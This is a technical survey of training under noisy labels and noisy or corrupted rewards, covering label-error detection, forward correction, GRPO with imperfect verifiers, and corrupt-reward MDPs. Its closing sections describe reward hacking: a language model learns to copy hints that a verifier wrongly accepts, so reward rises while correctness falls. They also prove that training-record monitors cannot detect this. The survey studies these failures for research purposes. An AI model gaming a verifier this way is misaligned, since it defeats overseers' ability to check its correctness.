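The procedure assumes class-conditional noise and items whose class is nearly certain. If the labels were clean and the text ambiguous, the model would make the same predictions, and the procedure would wrongly report 2,200 errors. It also misses the mislabeled parcel notices. If 40% of the mail is spam and all other labels are correct, both thresholds are about 0.99. The notices have predicted probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so they reach neither threshold and are not counted. The procedure can also count a correct label as an error if the message is rare and the model confidently classifies it as something more common.

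*Confident Learning* reports finding label errors in ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST and Amazon reviews, and training better models after removing suspected errors. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognized. The flagged labels are therefore useful for deciding what to check, but they still need checking.

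### A perfect matrix that didn't prevent memorization

Methods based on a transition matrix have a guarantee that these procedures lack. With enough data, forward correction finds the best classifier for clean labels. In practice it often does worse than sample selection, and many researchers blamed errors in the estimated matrix. In Han and colleagues' test with 45% of each digit's labels changed to one other digit, forward correction with an estimated matrix had 0.24% accuracy, far below random guessing.

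Feng and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026 by supplying the exact matrix. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs, compared with 120 in their standard runs, and left out the extra techniques that often accompany such methods. Forward correction did better than uncorrected training early on, especially on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy then fell until it was no better than the uncorrected network's. Because the matrix was exact, estimation error cannot explain this decline.

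Their diagnosis has three parts. They first compare the network that would be best for unlimited data with one that has memorized a finite dataset. With unlimited data, forward correction recovers the true class probabilities. To analyze memorization, they assume one noisy label for every possible input and a network that fits each label separately. For the annotator above, the corrected loss on a message labeled "legitimate" is

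−ln(0.9 − 0.5u),

where u is the network's probability of spam. It is lowest at u = 0. For a message labeled "spam", the loss is −ln(0.5u + 0.1), which is lowest at u = 1. Despite the exact matrix, the network copies every label.

In general, the memorizing network predicts the clean class most likely to produce the recorded label. When errors are spread evenly, below the noise level at which labels become useless, that class is always the recorded one. With other noise matrices, correction can change labels, rightly or wrongly. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, 45% of birds and 40% of dogs are labeled "dog", so the network predicts "bird" for everything labeled "dog". This corrects the mislabeled birds but misclassifies the correctly labeled dogs.

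The second part follows the training steps. Ordinary training pushes the prediction all the way toward the recorded label. Forward correction pushes it toward the probability of each clean class given that label and the network's current prediction. If the network gives a message a 90% probability of being spam and the label is "legitimate", the target is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 80%.

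This is a sensible response to one new label, but the network trains on the same label again in the next epoch. If the network moved all the way to its target each time, the target would fall from 80% to 64%, then 44%, then 26%. The calculation treats each repetition as new evidence, although with persistent noise, repeating the label adds no information. Real networks move only part of the way at each step, and training on similar messages pulls them back, so the collapse takes many epochs.

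The third part is that a noisy label gives less information about the true class probabilities than a clean one, whatever method the learner uses. This explains why noisy data make mistakes more likely, but not why forward correction loses its early advantage. More labels can make up for the missing information. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily toward that of training on only the correctly labeled examples.

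Assuming one label for every possible input usually makes the collapse look worse than it is. For ordinary training on digits, this assumption implies about 50% accuracy when half the labels are wrong and the errors are evenly spread. Han and colleagues measured 66%, probably because a new digit resembles many training digits with correct labels. When 45% of each digit's labels are changed to one other digit, the predicted accuracy of 55% is close to the measured 56.5%.

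The guarantee for forward correction assumes enough data to determine the class probabilities, so it doesn't cover a network that trains repeatedly on a limited dataset until it fits every label. Feng and colleagues restored part of the benefit by limiting memorization. They trained a linear classifier with forward correction and Mixup on features that a network had learned without labels. With 90% of CIFAR-10 labels randomized, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 82.5%, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix. At 20% noise, though, DivideMix was more accurate, reaching 96.1% to the linear classifier's 88.1%.

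### Human labels and pretrained features

Tests with artificial errors can make methods that assume those errors look better than they are. CIFAR-N avoids this problem by using human labels. In each of the two sets below, about 40% of the labels are wrong. The accuracies come from Fan and Li, who took some from earlier work and produced others themselves.

| Method | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | CIFAR-100N |
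|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.7% | 47.8% |
| Co-teaching | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| DivideMix | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| Best listed method from 2025 | 93.1% | 66.0% |
| Best listed method from 2026 | 93.5% | 66.6% |

Progress between 2025 and 2026 was small. Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training in this comparison, but such rankings depend on how carefully each method was run. The table also omits ProMix, which scored higher on both sets in the comparison described earlier.

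Pretrained features made a larger difference on CIFAR-100N. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features, which made no correction for the noise, scored 83.2%. A linear classifier has too few weights to memorize most of the errors, and noisy labels cannot damage features that stay fixed. Fan and Li measured this damage in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. They checked whether each mislabeled image was closer to the average image of its true class or to that of its recorded class. The share closer to the recorded class was 29.0% in an early layer and 99.7% in a late layer.

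Fixed features have to suit the task. On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs of which about 38.5% have wrong labels, Feng and colleagues' linear classifier on fixed features scored 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Letting the features change during training raised the score to 72.2%. Good features also don't correct concentrated errors. Even if they place all the parcel notices close together, most of those notices still have wrong labels.

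### Choosing when to stop without clean labels

Each of these methods has settings to choose, such as when to stop training, how many examples to discard or how much weight to give a prediction. A learner without clean labels can choose these settings by holding out some of the noisy labels and checking how often the network's predictions agree with them. Memorizing slips in the training set doesn't help the network predict slips on new messages, so a drop in agreement can show when memorization starts to do harm.

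This works if the errors are spread evenly, because they then preserve the ranking of classifiers. But heavy noise makes the differences in measured accuracy small. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong, networks with true accuracies of 90% and 85% agree with 18.9% and 18.3% of the held-out labels. With 5,000 held-out images, chance typically moves each figure by about 0.55 percentage points, so the learner would need a larger set to choose reliably.

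If error rates differ by class, the learner can compare models by balanced error or, if it knows the rates, use them to weight the disagreements between predictions and labels. If errors are concentrated on one kind of item, the learner can choose the wrong model by relying on held-out labels. For example, if fake parcel notices are labeled as legitimate, it would choose a filter that passes them all over one that catches them all, and a larger held-out set would make that choice more certain. The same error can occur when choosing between two methods by their agreement with noisy labels.

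Researchers often avoid this problem in published results by using clean test labels. Liu and colleagues point out that many of the results they compare are the best test accuracy reached at any time during training. They chose their own stopping point with a separate validation set. When they reported their best test accuracy instead, their CIFAR scores rose by 0.1 to 3.5 points, with the largest increase at 90% noise. A company with only noisy labels cannot use clean ones to choose when to stop, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy than such scores suggest.

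## Reward errors redrawn at every step

A neural network trains on the same wrong labels in every epoch, but a reinforcement learning agent usually gets a new reward for each action it tries. In the simplest case, the error in the reward is also redrawn at random each time. But many real verifiers repeat their mistakes on the same output, as a later section discusses.

### Noise that averages to zero

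Suppose a website earns an average reward of 0.6 from ad A and 0.5 from ad B, and individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faulty sensor adds a new random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1 to each reward. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, so A remains the better ad. But the variance of an individual reward rises from 0.25 to 1.25, so the website needs five times as many observations to tell the ads apart with the same confidence.

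The same is true of longer tasks. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of average rewards, and zero-mean noise doesn't change those averages. The best policy therefore stays the same, although the agent takes longer to find it.

### Flipped marks shrink and shift the reward

Errors in a verifier's marks don't average to zero. A correct answer can only lose its mark, and a wrong one can only gain one. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, with a fresh draw each time. A model that answers correctly with probability c then receives an average mark of

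0.1 + (0.8 − 0.1)c = 0.1 + 0.7c.

The false positives shift every average up by 0.1, and the factor 0.7 shrinks the differences between averages. Models with true accuracies of 60% and 50% get average marks of 0.52 and 0.45, so the better model still scores higher. The factor is the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The average marks rank models correctly when J is positive and in reverse order when it is negative.

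Unequal error rates shift the threshold between spam and legitimate mail, but finding a language model's best answer depends only on how the rewards rank the answers.

The shift can do harm when the agent controls how long a task lasts. In the game CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or the game reaches its limit of about 200 steps. Suppose noise turns 70% of these rewards into −1. The average reward per step is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent does best by dropping the pole at once, even though J is 0.3.

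When rewards have more than two levels, errors can also change their order. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that errors following a general table of probabilities can change which policy looks best. For example, suppose one action always earns 1, another always earns 2, and the sensor records a 2 as a 0 in 60% of cases. The second action then averages 0.8 and looks worse than the first.

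### Surrogate rewards

An agent that knows the error probabilities can remove both the shift and the shrinkage. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate, a number chosen so that its average over the noise equals the true reward. They compute the surrogates with the same matrix inverse that backward correction uses. For the verifier above, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. In the example with three reward levels, an observed 2 counts as 5, so the second action again averages 0.4 × 5 = 2.

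Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the best policy. In CartPole at a noise level of 0.7, one deep Q-learning agent scored 11.8 out of 200 with the noisy rewards and 195.2 with the surrogates. Averaging the noisy rewards without correcting them generally failed to reach the best policy, because averaging does not remove the bias.

Like corrected labels, surrogate rewards vary more than the true values. If the verifier errs on 45% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, J is 0.1, and the surrogate for a correct answer has a standard deviation of about 5. Wang and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of samples grows as 1/J². That is about twice the number needed with error-free rewards at J = 0.7, 11 times at 0.3 and 100 times at 0.1. Even without the correction, an agent that compared two answers by their raw marks would need just as many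 samples, because dividing by J enlarges the useful differences and the noise by the same factor.

The agent must also estimate the error probabilities. Wang and colleagues do this by majority vote. For each action in each state, they take the most common observed reward as the true one and count how often the others appear. This requires repeated visits, errors drawn independently at each visit, and a true reward that never varies. An action that earns a reward 70% of the time produces the same data as one that always earns a reward but whose sensor misses 30% of the rewards.

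The exact screen rarely repeats in video games, so Wang and colleagues estimated error rates by treating neighboring frames as the same state. With these estimates, average scores on five Atari games rose by 84.6% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3. At 0.3, the score on Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, but the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

### How GRPO turns marks into updates

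Training a language model on a verifier's marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, typically 8 or 16.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
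4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

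### The law of motion for wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during this process. In the simplest version, the model's answer to a question is either correct or wrong, and a single adjustable number z determines w through w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jw of all answers, where TPR is its true-positive rate, so the marks have standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct answer's mark is on average J higher than a wrong answer's. Standardizing divides this gap by σ, so the two average advantages differ by J/σ.

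Each answer moves z by its advantage times the slope of its log-probability. That slope is 1 − w for a wrong answer and −w for a correct one. Wrong answers make up a share w of the group and correct ones a share 1 − w, so the average movement of z is

w(1 − w) × (average advantage of wrong answers − average advantage of correct answers) = −w(1 − w)J/σ.

When z moves a little, w moves w(1 − w) times as far. With learning rate η, the share of wrong answers therefore changes at the rate

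dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, w falls toward zero and the model learns.
- If J is zero, w has no tendency to move in either direction.
- If J is below zero, w rises toward one and training destroys what the model knew.

The rate is also zero when w is exactly one, because the model never produces a correct answer for even a perfect verifier to reward. Progress is fastest on questions of medium difficulty.

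Real models can take many correct and incorrect approaches. Rad and colleagues extend the equation to this case, and the direction still depends only on the sign of J. Among the correct approaches, the one most likely at the start eventually replaces the others.

### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped the results at random with chosen probabilities. They did five training runs of 1,410 steps at each setting and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt.

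| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly due to the length limit, because the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded it, and a failing model may write more of those.

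σ can explain why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. On a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, all of them correct. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%, most of them wrong. By the equation, the model learns more than twice as fast with the first verifier. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to a result about the late stage of training, but that result implies faster learning with the second verifier. They show that once w is small, it shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them, where t is training time. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then multiplies the training time by about 3 without false negatives and by 10 with them. False positives therefore slow learning more on hard questions, and false negatives slow it more on questions the model has nearly mastered.

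### Whether noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that any verifier with J above zero eventually brings the model to the same end point. Their rule of thumb is that training takes 1/J times as long, or twice as long at J = 0.5. In the equation, however, the slowdown also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. With the verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, learning runs at about 70% of its noise-free speed when half the answers are wrong, and at about 45% when 95% are.

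Accuracy still differed between noise levels when training stopped, so their experiment doesn't show that the endpoints are equal. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the gap with more computation. It trained two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics with controlled errors and increased the number of answers per question, but the gap persisted. This is evidence against the hope that more computation can make up for a poor verifier, but it is a weak test of the theory because the number of answers per question doesn't appear in the law of motion. Larger groups make each update less random, but they don't make the average update larger, so a noisy run would still be behind after the same number of steps.

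A clearer exception is the KL penalty that many training programs add, which grows as the model departs from its starting point. The model settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to where it started. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise strictly lowers the final accuracy under such a penalty, though accuracy stays above the starting model's. For a question that the starting model gets right 30% of the time and a penalty weight of 2, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 54% with clean marks and 47% with the verifier above. Reducing the penalty helps, but training for longer doesn't. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium and set the penalty to zero in their experiment.

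### Corrections for language models

Surrogate rewards have no effect in standard GRPO because its third step, which standardizes the marks within each group, cancels them. The surrogate subtracts the false-positive rate from every mark and divides by J. Standardizing removes both the shift and the scaling, so the advantages are unchanged. A correction works only if it is applied after the standardizing step, or in a variant such as Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

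*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction uses the surrogate rewards and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, for example, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of −0.8. A correct answer's weight then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 10%, a wrong answer's weight averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore doesn't push correct answers either way but pushes wrong ones down, which has the same effect as pushing correct ones up. The false-positive rate changes only the strength of that push, so the correction doesn't need it.

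Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate through appeals, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. The checker may, for example, reject 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. The quality of the estimate depends on how accurately the model rechecks these answers. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, instead set aside a third of their tasks and labeled the outcomes correctly. Their verifier is a model that judges from the final screenshot whether an agent has finished a task on a computer. They warn that its error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

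All three groups report gains. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics. El Mansouri and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming when they estimated the error rates of existing reward models. Sumyk and Kosovan trained their agents with a different algorithm, and the agents' task completion rate was on average 5.1 points higher than that of agents trained on the raw verdicts.

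The simple theory doesn't predict most of these gains. If the error rates are the same for every answer to a question, the raw marks already move the model in the right direction on average, and correcting them changes only the step size. The gains may come from larger steps, from a better balance with the KL penalty, or from better weighting of questions whose error rates differ.

### Flipping one mark or a whole group

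Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters how errors are distributed within a group of answers to the same problem. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using groups of 16 answers. Each problem has three unit tests, and an answer's reward is the share it passes. They flipped test results in four ways, drawing new errors each time a problem came up in training. The table shows the final reward on 90 other problems at a noise rate of 10%, for Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B.

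| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results, for all answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one answer's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that affected the whole group did the least harm, although every test result had the same 10% chance of being wrong. Most of these figures come from only one or two training runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

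The standardizing step gives a reason to expect this pattern. If an error flips every mark in a group, each advantage keeps its size but changes sign, so the model steps in exactly the wrong direction. At a noise rate p, the model takes this wrong step with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p, so the average step is 1 − 2p times the clean one. Errors in different groups are independent, so they largely cancel over many questions.

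Flipping single marks makes the comparison inside the group less reliable. If marks are 1 or 0 and only one of 16 answers is correct, that answer's advantage is 3.9 with clean marks. With 10% noise, it averages 3.1 if the errors flip whole groups but only 2.3 if they flip single marks. The correct answer stands out less in the second case because the verifier usually accepts a few wrong answers as well. If all 16 answers are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them all the same mark, so the model doesn't change. Flipping single marks rewards at least one wrong answer in 81% of such groups, and the model then trains on random differences between the marks.

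Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group errors. They averaged the reward at two fixed points late in training, to avoid selecting moments when it happened to be high.

| Share of groups flipped | Average reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
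| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The drop stayed within one point at every error rate tested up to 20%. But the intervals at these rates include drops of about three points, and they reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, not the choice of problems. At 40% the drop is clear. The average step at that rate is only a fifth the size of the step with clean rewards, so slower learning could explain the drop, but a run of fixed length can't show whether the model would have caught up with more training.

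Even with 40% noise, the model solved 75.6% of problems with one attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training. With 16 attempts, it solved 89.4% in both cases. These figures are the best results from two runs per setting. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller loss on mathematics: a model reached 72% accuracy with 40% of rewards flipped and 75% with clean ones.

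Two features of the experiment by Plesner and colleagues limit how far its figures apply to other verifiers. Whole-group errors are the mildest of the four kinds, and few real verifiers are likely to err that way. The program also deducted 0.25 from any answer without a properly marked block of code, and the noise did not affect this penalty, so part of the improvement may be in formatting. In a separate trial on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, the score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% noise.

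### Why random rewards can improve a model

If a coin toss decides each mark, J is zero and the law of motion predicts no progress. Yet in 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained on random rewards. They attribute the improvement to a bias in a part of GRPO that the law of motion leaves out.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it clips them to keep the model from changing too much. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, a token (a word or part of a word) gets no further upward push once its probability exceeds 1.28 times its value at the start of the batch, and no downward push once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

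With random marks, upward and downward pushes are equally likely, so they cancel inside these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. Plesner and colleagues derive this remaining push for coin-toss marks and show that it points back toward the allowed range.

Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 90% can rise to at most 100%, or 1.11 times its old value, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.28 times and never gets the extra downward push. A token with a probability of 1% reaches that limit at 1.28%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens when they rise, but it pushes common tokens back up when they fall and doesn't limit their rise. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already did most often.

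Random rewards that push a model toward its usual method help if that method is also its best. Suppose that on 60% of problems a model uses a method that works 90% of the time, and on the rest it uses one that works 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 74%. If random rewards lead it to use the first method every time, its accuracy rises to 90%, although the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. If the usual method were the worse one, the same training would lower its accuracy, so the effect should depend on the model.

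Coin-toss rewards produced little or no improvement in the two programming experiments. The model that Rad and colleagues trained at J = 0 gained 0.6 points. When Plesner and colleagues flipped half of all groups, the late average was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and it varied greatly between runs. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute a related claim, that models can learn to reason from data that are entirely wrong. They argue that the datasets behind that claim were contaminated and that truly noisy data do substantial damage. Their criticism concerns wrong data rather than coin-toss rewards, so it doesn't rule out the clipping explanation.

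A rise in accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good. Training the same model again with rewards assigned by coin toss shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

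## Why hidden, persistent reward corruption cannot be learned away

An agent can average out reward errors that change at random from one step to the next. The robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower has a harder problem, because it gets the same false reward on every visit. Everitt and colleagues model this situation as a corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), which consists of:

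- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions
- a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a true reward function, which assigns a true reward to each state
- a corruption function, which turns a state and its true reward into an observed reward.

All three functions stay fixed, but the agent doesn't know them. It knows only that the real world belongs to a given class of possible worlds. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret, measured in true reward, across all worlds in the class.

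An agent can learn every observed reward by visiting each state once. After that, it is uncertain only about how observed rewards relate to true ones, and further visits provide no evidence about that.

### Every world has a mirror image

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimization.

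In this example, a robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower. The table shows the reward per step in two worlds that look the same to the robot.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any world and build its mirror image by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r. Adjust the corruption function so that every state still gives the same observed reward. The class contains all such functions, so it contains the mirror world too.
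2. A policy receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it collects a total of G in the first world over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The policy's regret there is M − G. The highest possible total in the mirror world is t − m, so its regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
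5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the first world to make M − m as large as possible gives the theorem.

In the example, M is 60 and m is 0 over 100 steps. A robot that always bakes has no regret in the first world but a regret of 60 in the mirror world. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 30 in both, and no policy can guarantee less. Over a million steps, these figures are 10,000 times as large, so the regret per step doesn't fall.

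Everitt and colleagues don't consider the theorem surprising, because if the class allows every corruption function, observed rewards can be unrelated to true ones. Designers have to assume something about the corruption to do better.

### A few false rewards are enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that should make the problem much easier. The designers have made some states safe from corruption, and only a few of the remaining states, called risky, are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. High rewards are also common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more.

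They compare two agents under these assumptions. One maximizes observed reward. The other uses observed reward only as evidence. It starts with a prior probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it explores, and maximizes expected true reward. With n risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, both agents can suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, even though the second agent's objective gives no value to a high observed reward, such as the shower's, for its own sake.

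Five risky states are enough to show how.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if A and E are corrupt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both possible worlds satisfy the assumptions. If the agent's prior treats corruption as unlikely, the agent explores all five states and then stays in E, which has the highest expected true reward. If A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1 in A. Its regret is 0.8 per step, the largest possible here, and nothing it observes in E would make it leave. In the same construction with 100 states, only 2% of the states are corrupt, but the regret is 0.99 per step.

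Giving the agent a prior that makes it more suspicious only changes which world it fails in. Suppose the agent distrusts the highest reward and settles in D. The class also contains a world where D's true reward is 0.2 and A's is 1. The same argument applies to any prior that leads the agent to prefer a single state, as nearly all priors do.

This result is about the worst case. The agent maximizes expected true reward under its prior, so if the prior matches how often real sensors fail, no other policy does better on average. But the agent can't use its observed rewards to check whether the prior is right about worlds that produce the same observations.

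Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

- **Fewer corrupt states.** One can be enough. Suppose the observed rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. Either of the last two states might have a true reward of only 0.2, and an agent that settles in the wrong one loses 0.8 per step.
- **Smaller errors.** If observed and true rewards never differed by more than 0.1, choosing the highest observed reward would cost at most 0.2 per step. Everitt and colleagues considered a limit of this kind, but all their examples of corruption violate it.
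- **A less committed agent.** An agent that picks at random among many states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation, has a much lower regret bound under the same assumptions, because few of those states can be corrupt.
- **Evidence from elsewhere.** The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reward against. Decoupled feedback, which gives it evidence about a state's reward from other states, can remove this obstacle.

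The high regret therefore comes from large errors that the agent can't cross-check, combined with a policy that commits to one state, so making corrupt states rarer doesn't prevent it.

In a simulation, Everitt and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, up to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. After a million steps, a standard Q-learning agent had an average observed reward of about 0.92. With four goal tiles, its average true reward was about 0.01.

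### When reward rises and correctness falls

A verifier that always accepts the same wrong answers creates a similar problem for a language model. Moya and colleagues study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of all responses that it accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is a, so it doesn't depend on h. The share of all responses that are correct is

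a(1 − h).

If a and h change at rates a′ and h′, correctness changes at the rate (1 − h)a′ − ah′. Reward therefore rises while correctness falls when a′ is positive and

ah′ > (1 − h)a′.

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. For example, if the verifier accepts 80% of responses and 30% of those are wrong, 56% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 81% and the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises to 32%, correctness falls to about 55%. Moya and colleagues analyze an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient of the reward. Acceptance never falls under such training, and they prove that whenever correctness is falling, reward is rising.

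They also work out when h grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses most quickly. As long as all three kinds occur, h grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term containing h is never negative. It arises because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so errors that are already common get more reinforcement. The other term measures whether changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. If this term is negative enough, h falls.

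In the simplest example, a model answers a single prompt with the correct response 20% of the time, an accepted error 30% of the time and a rejected response 50% of the time. Each response has its own adjustable score. Training raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability, so the error's score rises 1.5 times as fast as the correct response's, even though both earn the same reward. At first, both become more likely as the rejected response becomes less likely. Once the model almost never gives the rejected response, the error keeps becoming more likely and the correct response becomes less likely.

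In simulations with many responses, the outcome also depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the start. But the starting share wasn't the only factor. In another set of runs that all started at 30%, only the features of the rejected responses varied, and they determined whether correctness kept rising or soon fell.

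Moya and colleagues then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. Because the model had already learned to copy hints before GRPO, the experiment shows that training can amplify this behavior but not that the model would discover it.

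At the start, the verifier accepted all correct responses and about 56% of wrong ones, so Youden's J was about 0.44. The law of motion in the previous section predicts that a model improves when J is positive, but in its simplest form it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a question. Here, some wrong answers always passed and others never did, and training moved the model toward the ones that passed. By the end, the verifier accepted about 99% of wrong responses, so J was close to zero.

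### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues assume a training log that contains every prompt, response and mark, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. The verifier's marks are its only information about correctness. They prove that nobody can use this log to guarantee any of the following.

No test based on the training record can detect whether the verifier accepts wrong responses. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same marks in both. If the random choices are also the same, the model makes the same updates and produces the same responses at every step, so the two records are identical. Any alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds.

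Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help a monitor identify which ones. If we divide the accepted responses into correct and wrong in any way, then swap the two groups, both versions contain errors and produce the same record. A monitor that uses the record to judge an accepted response is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its chance of error is at least one half in at least one of them.

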